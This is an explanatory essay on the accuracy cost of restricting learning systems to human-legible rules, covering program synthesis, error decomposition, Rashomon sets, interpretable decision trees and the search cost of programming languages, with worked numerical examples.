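# What Restricting an AI System to Human-Legible Hypotheses Costs in Capability

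## What a human-legible hypothesis space is and how its cost is measured

A machine-learning system takes in data and produces a rule for handling new cases. Its hypothesis space is the set of all rules it can produce. In most current AI systems, these rules are neural networks, each made up of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can simply read to see how the system decides. A designer can instead restrict the system to legible rules, which a competent person can read, follow and check against cases, such as short programs, decision trees or circuits with few connections. Doctors and engineers who act on a prediction can then examine the rule behind it, scientists may learn from the rule, and whoever is responsible for a powerful AI system has a chance of finding a fault before it does harm.

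The restriction can make the system worse at its job. There may be no legible rule that fits the task well (the error of the best available rule is called "approximation error"), the system may pick a poor rule because it has seen too little data ("estimation error"), or the search for a good rule may run out of time. The restriction can also help, because a learner with fewer rules to choose from has fewer ways to go wrong. Measuring the loss in capability requires deciding what counts as legible and which units to use, and researchers differ on both.

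### One puzzle, solved twice

*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses spreadsheet puzzles such as this one. If "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" becomes "State: Minnesota", what should "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)" become?

One way to answer is to write a small program that skips past the comma and the space after it, copies everything up to the opening bracket, and puts "State: " in front. The program prints "State: New Jersey" when run on the new line. A reader can follow each step and see in advance that a line without a bracket would break it. The other way is to give a neural network the worked example and the new line and have it generate the answer. The network will probably also output "State: New Jersey", and it might well handle a missing bracket, because it learned in training that New Jersey is a state. But it doesn't produce a rule that anyone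 could inspect.

The first procedure is induction and the second is transduction. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) define both in terms of example inputs x_train, their outputs y_train, and a test input x_test. Induction first finds a function f for which f(x_train) ≈ y_train, then computes the answer as f(x_test). Transduction predicts the answer directly from the examples and x_test, without finding f. Lee and colleagues trace the case for transduction to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who advised against solving a more general problem as a step toward solving a specific one.

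When f is a program, induction is a form of program synthesis. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, in *Program Synthesis*, define program synthesis as automatically finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, expressed as some kind of specification. In the puzzle, the specification is a single example. The system that proposes programs is the synthesizer. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, counts ordinary machine learning as a special case in which the specification is a data set. He names FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, as the first commercial application of program synthesis. FlashFill solves puzzles much like the one above.

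*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) uses "program" for source code, for rules in English and even for the weights of a network tuned to one task. *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* (Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) uses it only for source code in a human-readable language, which is the useful sense for questions of legibility. The 2016 paper also describes learning programs from examples as machine learning whose hypothesis space is the set of legal programs in some language.

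The choice of language therefore matters a good deal. A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task. A DSL for the puzzle might offer three operations: find a character, copy the text between two positions, and join two pieces of text. Its programs could edit text but couldn't add up a column of figures. Li and colleagues instead let their synthesizer write any Python program, to cover unusual tasks that a DSL would exclude.

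Even in a narrow language, several programs can fit the same example perfectly. The rule "copy the last word before the bracket" also turns the Conger line into "State: Minnesota", but it gives "State: Jersey" for Princeton. A program that always prints "State: Minnesota" fits the Conger line too. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these programs is its inductive bias. The term goes back to work by Tom Mitchell in 1980. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) summarises that work, in which a bias is any basis for choosing between generalisations other than fit to the observed cases, and a learner without one can do no better than memorise those cases. A bias can also lead to the wrong choice. Preferring the shortest program is often sensible, but here it would select the one that always prints "State: Minnesota".

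Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which remove hypotheses from the space, from soft biases, which keep every hypothesis but rank some above others. For example, using a DSL is a restriction bias, while preferring short programs is a soft one. Wilson holds that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because a soft preference can protect equally well against bad generalisations without excluding the true hypothesis. If that is right, the justification for requiring legibility has to be what people gain from reading the rule, even if accuracy also improves.

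### Readable, testable and provably correct

A legible rule has not necessarily been checked, although people often speak as if it had. A rule is readable if a person can follow it, testable if someone can run it on cases with known answers and rely on the result, and provably correct if a mathematical argument covers every input the specification allows. A rule can have any one of these properties without the other two.

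Binary search, the standard method for finding an entry in a sorted list, repeatedly checks the middle and discards the half that cannot contain the entry. It takes about a dozen lines of code. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) describes a version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley proved correct, tested and published in a textbook, but which contained a bug that went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's own version in the Java library had the same bug. The faulty line computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but a whole number in Java cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, so for lists of about a billion entries the sum overflows to a negative number and the program crashes. Many programmers could read the line without noticing the fault. The tests had used shorter lists, and the proof evidently assumed numbers without an upper limit. Readable code therefore gives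 people a chance to find a fault but doesn't ensure that they will, and a proof of correctness is reliable only if its assumptions match the machine.

Even on much smaller problems, a program can pass every available test and still be wrong. Li and colleagues worked on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver typically sees about three worked examples and must produce the output for a new grid. About 9% of the programs that reproduced all of a puzzle's worked examples still gave the wrong answer on the new grid. A network's direct answer can't be checked even this way, because there is no f to run on the examples.

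Rules in plain English are readable but only loosely testable. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes a system that at first wrote Python functions for ARC-AGI puzzles, which Berman valued because they are "deterministic and testable". The Python became unwieldy on harder puzzles, so Berman had a language model write English instructions instead, and scored them by having further copies of the model carry them out on the worked examples. This score measures the instructions together with the model that interprets them, and a different model, or the same one on another run, may carry out the same sentence differently. The same is true of the decision trees in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024), which consist of written instructions to a language model. The paper sets a strict standard for readability, requiring that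 a person with no knowledge of the field could apply the rule unaided. The rules can meet that standard even though the language model that applies them remains opaque.

It is also possible to prove properties of a network that people cannot read. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for doing this with neural networks built from ReLU nodes, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each node is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns to examine. Reluplex at first ignores the switching, solves the remaining linear equations, and splits into separate cases only where it must. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that researchers used it to verify properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 such nodes each. The proofs establish that the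 outputs stay within stated bounds for every input in a stated range, but they do not explain how the networks arrive at their advice. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends this work to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

People can read some code line by line and still not understand it. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes a search for large hypercubes inside a certain graph of permutations. Overnight, AlphaEvolve, a program-writing system from Google DeepMind, produced a Python program that did far better than anything the mathematicians had found. They could run and score the program, but they did not know why it worked. They needed several days to "decompile" it into an idea, which turned out to be a natural construction within a constant factor of the best possible. Length can also make code hard to understand. The chess models in *Programmatic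 Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) run to as many as 50,000 lines of generated code.

Legibility therefore comes in degrees, and two programs in the same language can differ widely in it. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) evolved many programs that predict how players behave in a game, then studied the simplest program that fitted well rather than the one that fitted best. The researchers measured simplicity by Halstead effort, a score based on the operators and operands in the code. Formal substitutes for legibility are harder to find. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) defines a solution-writer as checkable if its solutions are always correct and convince a verifier, and no adversary can convince the verifier to accept a wrong one. The paper acknowledges that this definition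 may not capture everything people want from legibility.

### Must the searcher be legible too?

A designer can require only that the finished rule be legible, or make the far stricter demand that the procedure that found it be legible too.

Synthesizers built before large language models largely met both. Alur, Singh and colleagues describe the task in *Search-based Program Synthesis* as finding a program that agrees with all the user's examples and fits a given syntactic template. The search follows rules its programmers wrote, so one can in principle trace why it returned one program and rejected another. According to Solar-Lezama, such techniques could produce only fairly small programs and could not use natural-language instructions, though within those limits they rediscovered Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices.

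Most recent results concern the weaker demand. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites the better programs in a population and separate deterministic code runs and scores each new version. People read the final programs. Poesia and Sampaio have a language model write Python functions that each compute one feature of the data, such as the difference in material between two chess players, and a decision tree combines the features into a prediction. *SeqMaestro* (2026) does much the same for genetic sequences, and also has the language model write a sentence on why each feature might matter. That sentence is best read as a hint about biology, not as a record of how the model came to propose the feature.

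*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) goes furthest in separating solving a problem from making the solution checkable. An unrestricted model solves the problem, and a second model translates the solution into a checkable form without changing the answer. By design, the translation does not reduce the solver's accuracy, but it is an open question how often a faithful translation exists.

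Using an opaque searcher does little to hinder a reader's judgment of the rule it finds, because a faulty program is faulty whoever wrote it. But the reader can't see what the search overlooked, and the search can be erratic. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) notes that only 4 of 140 independent runs of FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, reached its best-known mathematical result. Opacity is also more of a concern when the program is long and the reader has reason to distrust the model that wrote it. *EvoMaestro* (2026) adds an interactive layer that lets experts follow and steer an evolutionary search. They can see the history of the candidates, but the model that writes them remains opaque. A small loss of capability measured with an opaque searcher is therefore almost no evidence about the loss under a stricter requirement that the searcher be legible too, which would rule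 out the language model.

### Units of cost

Researchers report the cost of legibility as points of accuracy lost at equal resources, as a cost multiplier (how many times more data or computation the legible system needs to reach equal accuracy), or as the number of tasks the legible system fails to solve at any budget anyone has tried. These measures can give very different results, as the following invented figures show for two systems on the same 100 tasks.

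| Budget per task | Solved by unrestricted system | Solved by legible system |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 76 | 74 |
| $1 | 80 | 76 |
| $4 | 84 | 78 |
| $16 | 86 | 80 |
| $64 | 87 | 82 |

At $1 per task, the legible system scores 4 points below its rival, a gap many users would accept. But to solve 80 tasks, it needs $16 per task while its rival needs $1, so the cost multiplier is 16. The multiplier is only 4 at 76 tasks. At 84 tasks it hasn't been measured, but it must exceed 16. If 6 of the 82 tasks the legible system solves at $64 per task are ones its rival never solves, then both systems solve the other 76. The rival also solves 11 tasks that the legible system can't, although their scores differ by only 5.

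The slope of the curve links the first two units. If the legible system gains s points with each doubling of its budget and trails by g points, it catches up after g/s doublings, so the multiplier is 2^(g/s). In the table s is 1, so a gap of 4 points gives a multiplier of 2⁴ = 16. On a task where each doubling brought 30 points, a 30-point gap would be large in points but would take only twice the budget to close. Real slopes vary. Chollet and colleagues verified a harness (software that gives a model a working procedure) that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the second version of ARC-AGI from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31. That is 23 points for 38 times the money, or between 4 and 5 points per doubling if the gains came evenly.

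*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a paper on training efficiency, defines a function f(C) such that a better method with computation C/f(C) matches a worse method with computation C. If the legible system is the worse method, it needs f(C) times as much computation as the better one. This multiplier can change with scale, so a figure from small experiments may not hold for large ones.

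Whether synthesis or direct prediction uses less compute also depends on the number of inputs. A synthesizer uses compute once to find a program, which then runs with almost none, whereas direct prediction uses compute on every new input. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, direct prediction on 119 text puzzles with four new lines each took 476 calls to a language model, one per line. If finding a program takes 40 calls, synthesis needs ten times as many calls as direct prediction for a sheet of 4 lines, but only a hundredth as many for a sheet of 4,000.

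### What makes a comparison fair

The two systems should learn from the same data, start from the same base model and use the same amount of computation. Li and colleagues come close. They trained their inductive and transductive models on the same synthetic puzzles, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and repeated the training with different random seeds to rule out luck. But they did not match test-time compute, the computation used on a problem after training. The inductive model generated up to 2,048 programs per puzzle, while the transductive one searched with a beam of 20 candidate answers. This mismatch is hard to avoid, because extra programs are useful when they can be tested on the examples, while extra untested answers are much less useful. Plotting each system's accuracy against its compute budget is more informative than comparing a single pair of scores.

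When exact matches are unavailable, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) offers a workable substitute. Its method is to find a smaller improved model that beats a larger unimproved one, if possible with the same architecture and training method, and use the ratio of the larger model's training computation to the smaller's as a lower bound on the gain. By the same reasoning, if a legible system with ten times the computation of an unrestricted one still performs worse, the multiplier for legibility is more than ten.

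The "same data" condition is hard to meet when a language model writes the programs, because the programs can also draw on what the language model learned in its own training. A legible chess model built this way can benefit from chess books in that training data, whereas a network trained only on the task's examples cannot. *SeqMaestro* partly avoids this problem by pairing each source of features with four kinds of model, three interpretable and one a black box (XGBoost), so that one can change the model while holding the features fixed.

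Published prices are a poor basis for calculating how many times more one system costs than another. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports a score of 57.5% at $0.25 per task, alongside 53.6% at about $29 for Berman's 2024 program-writing system. The second price is over a hundred times the first, but the systems used different models, dates and test protocols, and the paper warns against treating the figures as a head-to-head comparison.

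The choice of tasks can hide the entire loss in capability. For their main results, Lee and colleagues kept only puzzles for which the synthesizer had produced at least one right and one wrong candidate program, which is reasonable for studying how to choose between candidates. Their best method solved 93.3% of the text puzzles in this subset but 82.5% of the full set, which includes puzzles for which the synthesizer never wrote a correct program.

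## How narrowing the hypothesis space changes accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the best-known chart of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability was drawn without data and has no units on its axes. DARPA, the US defence research agency, included the chart when it announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016. It places learning methods along a smooth curve, with accuracy falling as explainability rises, which reflects the common assumption that a model must lose accuracy as it becomes easier to understand. *The Quest for Interpretable and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise calls the chart a "notional plot". Rudin also doubts that anyone could plot real data on it fairly, because a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 and a deep network from 2018 differ in much more than legibility.

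*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) presents a small mathematical model in which requiring legibility can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on the task and the amount of data.

### Two kinds of error

Let H be the full hypothesis space and H_I the subset that people judge interpretable. The model allows any standard of interpretability, as long as people apply it without consulting the training data. They judge a rule by how it is written, so a tangled formula may fall outside H_I even if a tidy formula that computes the same thing falls inside. The learner uses empirical risk minimization, which means it returns the rule with the fewest errors on the training examples. It searches only H_I when the rule must be interpretable, and all of H otherwise.

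A rule's risk R(h) is the probability that it misclassifies a new case. Write R*(H) for the lowest risk of any rule in H. The risk of the rule ĥ that the learner returns is then

R(ĥ) = R*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R*(H)].

The first term is the approximation error and the bracket is the estimation error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who learns to pick good mangoes from their colour and softness. Suppose good mangoes are neither hard nor mushy, and the shopper considers only rules that draw a straight line across a plot of colour against softness. No line separates the good mangoes from the bad, so even the best line makes many mistakes. These mistakes are the approximation error, and tasting more mangoes won't reduce them. If the shopper has tasted only five mangoes, several quite different lines will fit all five, and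 the shopper may add estimation error by choosing a poor one.

Restricting H to the subset H_I can never lower the approximation error. Every rule in H_I is also in H, so the best rule in H is at least as good as the best in H_I, or R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I). This inequality holds for any restriction, whether or not it has to do with interpretability.

Estimation error, by contrast, tends to fall as the class narrows. Let g be the largest gap between training error and risk for any rule in the class. The returned rule's risk is at most g above its training error, which is no higher than the training error of the class's best rule. The best rule's training error is at most g above its risk. The returned rule's risk therefore exceeds the best rule's by at most 2g, so the estimation error is at most 2g. A narrower class has fewer rules that could do misleadingly well on the sample, so its g is the same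 or smaller.

The effect on accuracy depends on whether the restriction increases approximation error more than it reduces estimation error. With far more data than the capacity of H requires, both classes have little estimation error, so the restriction can reduce it by almost nothing. Accuracy then falls by about the approximation gap, R*(H_I) − R*(H), or stays level if that gap is negligible. With less data, the unrestricted learner may overfit badly while the restricted one does not. If the reduction in estimation error matches the approximation gap, accuracy stays level, and if it exceeds the gap, accuracy rises. Dziugaite and colleagues use these cases to reconcile studies that found a trade-off with studies in which interpretable models did as well or better.

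### A worked example

For a class with a finite number of rules, one can calculate a limit on g. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that for one fixed rule and m independent examples, training error and risk differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). For |H| rules, the chance that any of them breaks the limit is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to a tolerated failure probability δ, solving for ε and doubling it gives

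risk ≤ best risk + 2√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

This formula suits programs because, as *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) notes, there are at most |Σ|^L programs of length L over an alphabet Σ. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, five-symbol programs form a class of 2³⁰, about a billion, and 500-symbol programs form a class of 2³⁰⁰⁰. Suppose the short programs are the legible ones, and the best of them has a risk of 8%, while the best long program has a risk of 3%. With δ = 0.05, each guarantee below holds with 95% probability.

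| Training examples | Guaranteed risk, legible class | Guaranteed risk, large class |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15.0% | 67.5% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| 1.32 million | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 10 million | 8.2% | 5.0% |

At 100,000 examples, the legible class has the better guarantee by 13 points. The two guarantees are equal near 1.3 million examples, and at 10 million the large class's is better by about 3 points. These guarantees are upper limits on the error, so a learner searching the large class might still do well at 10,000 examples, even though its guarantee there is worse than a coin toss.

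For both classes, the estimation term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. The large class needs about 85 times as much data as the legible one to bring this term down to a given size, so the legible class has an advantage when data is limited. That advantage fades as data grows. Because of its approximation gap, the legible class can't get below 8% error with any amount of data, so it can't reach a target of 7%.

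Extending the language can close the gap, and more data also reduces the extra error that a larger class introduces. Suppose new building blocks enlarge the legible class from 2³⁰ to 2⁶⁰ programs and lower its best risk from 8% to 7.5%. At 100,000 examples the guarantee gets slightly worse, from 10.2% to 10.5%, because the larger class needs more data. At 10 million it improves from 8.2% to 7.8%. Structural risk minimization, a method due to Vapnik, chooses between classes automatically. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, the learner works with a series of classes and picks the rule that minimizes training error plus a penalty that grows with the capacity of the rule's class. The penalty shrinks as data accumulates, so the learner can use richer classes.

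Larger rules don't always close the gap, however. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and Mansour, 2024) studies decision trees whose questions all come from one simple family, with complexity measured by depth. It proves that if even a slightly nontrivial limit on the depth needed can be guaranteed in advance, then some fixed depth is enough for any data distribution and any desired accuracy. A designer then doesn't have to keep deepening the tree to gain accuracy, though a tree of that fixed depth may still be larger than anyone wants to read.

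### Why the large class may do better than its guarantee

The worked example probably makes the legible class look better than it should, partly because it assumes that estimation error shrinks at the same slow rate for both classes. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class contains a nearly perfect rule, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m rather than 1/√m. If the best program in the large class made no mistakes, the standard guarantee would be (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m, which is 2.1% at 100,000 examples. The legible class, still with a best risk of 8%, would fall behind at about 15,000 examples instead of 1.3 million. The advantage of a small class is therefore least secure on tasks where some complicated rule is almost always right.

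The calculation also treats every program in the large class as equally likely in advance. Wilson, who favours soft preferences over hard restrictions, relies on a bound that drops this assumption. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

risk of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

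The size of the hypothesis space doesn't appear in the guarantee. Suppose a learner keeps all 2³⁰⁰⁰ programs but spreads half the total weight evenly over the 2³⁰ legible ones. Each legible program then has a weight of at least 2⁻³¹, compared with 2⁻³⁰ if the learner had discarded the others. The learner can still choose a long program when no short one fits, and at 100,000 examples the guarantee for a legible program loosens by less than 0.02 of a percentage point.

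Wilson illustrates the idea by fitting curves to data sets of different sizes and complexity. A 15th-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher powers matched or outperformed both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every data size. The same theory covers neural networks if the weight is replaced with the size of the compressed model file, and this has produced informative bounds for models with billions of parameters. Bounds based on the size of the hypothesis class are uninformative for such networks, which can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well.

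Sterkenburg and colleagues object to many explanations of this kind. Classical theory has a theorem linking the simplicity of a class to good generalisation. Newer accounts, they argue, call individual models simple because they have small weights or short descriptions, but lack a comparable theorem. Wilson's bound is a theorem, but it holds for any weighting of the rules fixed in advance, including one that favours convoluted rules. The guarantee is stronger when the weighting favours rules that turn out to fit, so short rules benefit only if they were favoured and do fit. The classical guarantee is also the same for a billion unreadable programs as for a billion readable ones. Legibility therefore helps accuracy only insofar as it keeps the class small or happens to suit the task.

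### Rashomon sets

The long-run loss of accuracy depends mainly on the approximation gap, whose size the theory so far does not determine. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that the gap is close to zero for many practical problems.

Her argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines a Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose training error is within some margin θ of the lowest in that class. If θ is 0.01 and the best model errs on 20% of the training examples, the set contains every model in the class that errs on 21% or less.

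Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains this geometrically. It treats models as points in a space, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within distance δ. A large Rashomon set can hold many non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

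Semenova and colleagues also calculate an artificial case in which 1% of 100,000 models are nearly optimal and a smaller class is drawn from them all at random. If the smaller class has 526 models, there is at least a 99% chance that a guarantee relating its lowest training error to the lowest risk in the full class holds. If only 0.1% of the models are nearly optimal, the smaller class needs 5,156. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody picks simple models at random. Real legible classes are highly selected, and they might all lie in a part of the space that contains no good models.

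The general theorem therefore assumes that the Rashomon set is large, that each good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that the loss changes smoothly, so that models close to each other have similar errors. One version of the argument instead assumes that a simple model has nearly optimal risk on new cases. According to the paper, nobody can check this assumption, because it concerns the unknown distribution behind the data. The paper's indirect test is to run several different standard algorithms on the data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search for a legible model is more likely to succeed.

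### The part played by noise

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why large Rashomon sets might be common in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Outcomes in these fields are partly random. For instance, whether a released prisoner offends again may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody can predict from a prison record.

Their argument has four steps. Noise in the outcomes raises the variance of a model's measured error. Higher variance makes training results a poorer guide to performance on new cases. Analysts see this on held-out data and choose a simpler class of models. In that simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best one. The paper proves versions of the first two steps and reports the fourth on 19 data sets. When the researchers added label noise to four real data sets, cross-validation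 selected shallower decision trees.

If random errors flip a fraction ρ of the labels, a rule whose true risk is r will appear to have an error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)r. With 20% of the labels flipped, the best risks in the worked example, 8% and 3%, appear as 24.8% and 21.8%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, and the large class needs about 3.7 million examples to overtake the legible one, up from 1.3 million. Noise of this kind permanently reduces the disadvantage of a legible model, but enough data would still reveal the remaining 3-point gap.

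Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, goes further and concludes that the trade-off does not exist when outcomes are noisy. The theorems support the weaker claim that it disappears when outcomes are noisy and the simple class approximates the complex one well enough. Whether the simple class does so depends on which models count as simple. Rudin includes optimized decision trees and generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable. In a linear model, the predicted risk of reoffending must rise or fall with age at a constant rate, whereas an additive model can let it fall and then level off. According to Rudin, Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity partly because he had only linear models and poorly optimized trees in mind.

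Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, likewise find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they say that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly in very small models. These findings are consistent because the paper treats sparsity as only one part of interpretability. The trade-off with sparsity is more relevant for rules that a person has to read from start to finish, because their length matters a great deal.

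Rudin makes another argument, which the error decomposition leaves out because it treats the data as fixed. She worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and from cable records dating back to the 1880s. Rudin reports that on a fixed version of the data, algorithms differed by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simple models, and their criticism exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. Correcting these improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. A team with an opaque model could have found some of the same faults, but would have had less information to find them with. Legibility helped here because people used it to improve the data, so a benchmark with fixed data would have missed the benefit.

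### Images and text

Large neural networks are far ahead on images and language, the domains of the most impressive AI systems. Rudin accepts this objection and attributes the lead to how little randomness there is in the labels. If a photograph contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", so randomness does little to hide the difference between a good model and a slightly worse one. The Rashomon set may then be small, which would remove the main premise of the argument for a simple model.

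Raw inputs also make it harder for a simple hypothesis class to approximate a complex one. Unlike a patient's age, a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short rule about a few pixels is unlikely to recognise a chair. Rudin and colleagues similarly distinguish tables of meaningful variables, on which most algorithms perform about equally well, from raw images, sound or text, on which neural networks do better.

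Rudin responds by changing what interpretability means for images. She describes networks with an added layer that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. To classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, the network adds up how closely its head, throat and feathers match stored examples. These similarities are part of the calculation, not an explanation constructed afterwards. The networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

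This is good evidence that some useful constraints reduce accuracy only slightly on images. It is weaker evidence about legible rules, because an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities. A person can see which patches the network matched but can't follow why it scored them as similar. Rudin and colleagues themselves distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, from partially interpretable ones, and the image models that keep their accuracy are only partially interpretable.

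The gap is wider still for language. In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. She also accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs in a medical scan. Her case that legibility need not reduce accuracy is therefore strongest for noisy, high-stakes decisions based on tables of meaningful variables. It leaves open how much capability a general-purpose language model would lose by being made legible.

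### When the smaller formula is harder to find

Even if a legible rule fits perfectly, a learner may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues count this as optimization error, the difference between the training error a search achieves and the lowest the class allows. They use a textbook example in which the legible formula and a much longer one compute the same function, so approximation error plays no part.

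Each legible formula has three groups of yes-or-no conditions and accepts a case that meets every condition in at least one group. A lender might approve applicants who are employed and free of debt, or who own a house and are over 30, or who have a guarantor. Logicians call this a three-term formula in disjunctive normal form, or 3-term DNF.

With n yes-or-no variables there are at most 3³ⁿ such formulas, because each group can require a variable, forbid it or ignore it. The logarithm of that number grows only in proportion to n, so a modest number of examples is enough to identify a good formula. But no algorithm can find one in polynomial time for every data set, even when a perfect formula exists, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

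The task becomes easy if the learner may write its answer differently. The lender's rule is equivalent to a list of requirements, each with one condition from every group:

- employed, or owns a house, or has a guarantor
- employed, or over 30, or has a guarantor
- free of debt, or owns a house, or has a guarantor
- free of debt, or over 30, or has a guarantor

An applicant must satisfy all four. To learn such a list, an algorithm can start with every possible three-way requirement and cross out any that an approved applicant fails. It never crosses out a requirement in the true rule, so the remaining requirements still reject every applicant the lender rejected. With 20 variables, the algorithm starts from 40³ = 64,000 requirements, counting each variable and its negation, which a computer can check quickly.

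The longer form has drawbacks. Three groups of ten conditions, 30 in all, expand into 1,000 requirements, which few people would read. The learner may also need more data, because the bound on the number of examples grows with n³ instead of n. A designer also can't rely on learning the longer form first and shortening it afterwards. If a fast method could always turn the learned longer form into an equally accurate three-group formula, the two steps together would solve the problem that is supposed to be intractable.

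This result describes the worst case, and the loss of accuracy on real data is often smaller. Rudin describes CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every list could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small data set, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it found a provably optimal list of three rules in under a minute. The list predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors.

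Better search has also changed the assessment of decision trees. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading CART, his own 1984 algorithm, which chooses one split at a time and never checks whether a different tree would be better overall. Modern optimizers can find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

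## How the design of the language sets what can be found

Searching for a program is harder than searching for a decision tree, because even a small programming language allows an enormous number of programs. The number a search must consider depends on the language's building blocks, so the choice of blocks largely determines which programs a machine can find in the time it has.

### Counting the candidates

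The simplest way to find a program is to try them all, shortest first. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) describes a common version called top-down enumeration. The search starts with an empty program, which is a single gap, and fills the gap with each building block in turn. Some blocks, such as a fixed piece of text, complete the program. Others, such as "join two pieces of text", leave new gaps, which the search fills the same way. Once a program has no gaps, the search runs it on the examples and checks the result. If the language contains a program that fits the examples, this method will eventually find it.

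The search can take a very long time. If a program takes n choices and each choice is among k blocks, there are k × k × … × k = kⁿ candidates. With 20 blocks and 9 choices, that is 20⁹, or about 5.1 × 10¹¹. The true number is somewhat lower because the grammar rules out combinations such as adding a number to a word. A designer might hope to shorten the programs by widening the language to 60 blocks. The table shows the effect, assuming a computer that tests a million programs per second.

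| Blocks | Choices needed | Candidates | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 6 days |
| 60 | 6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ | 13 hours |
| 60 | 7 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 32 days |
| 60 | 9 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 320 years |

If the 40 new blocks cut the program from 9 choices to 6, the search gets about eleven times shorter. If they don't help with the task, the program still takes 9 choices and the search gets about 20,000 times longer. The search also gets longer if the new blocks save only two choices.

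Adding one well-chosen block works much better. If the new block replaces four of the old choices, the program needs 6 choices from 21 blocks. That leaves 86 million candidates, which the computer can test in a minute and a half. Tasks that don't need the new block take only about 55% longer.

### When a model proposes the programs

A language model trained on a lot of code can find a program in far fewer tries than enumeration, because it favors likely blocks instead of giving every block an equal chance. Suppose the model writes a program one choice at a time and gives the right choice a probability of 1/2 at each step. It then writes the right 6-choice program with probability (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, so it needs 64 tries on average. An enumerator with 60 blocks might need 47 billion.

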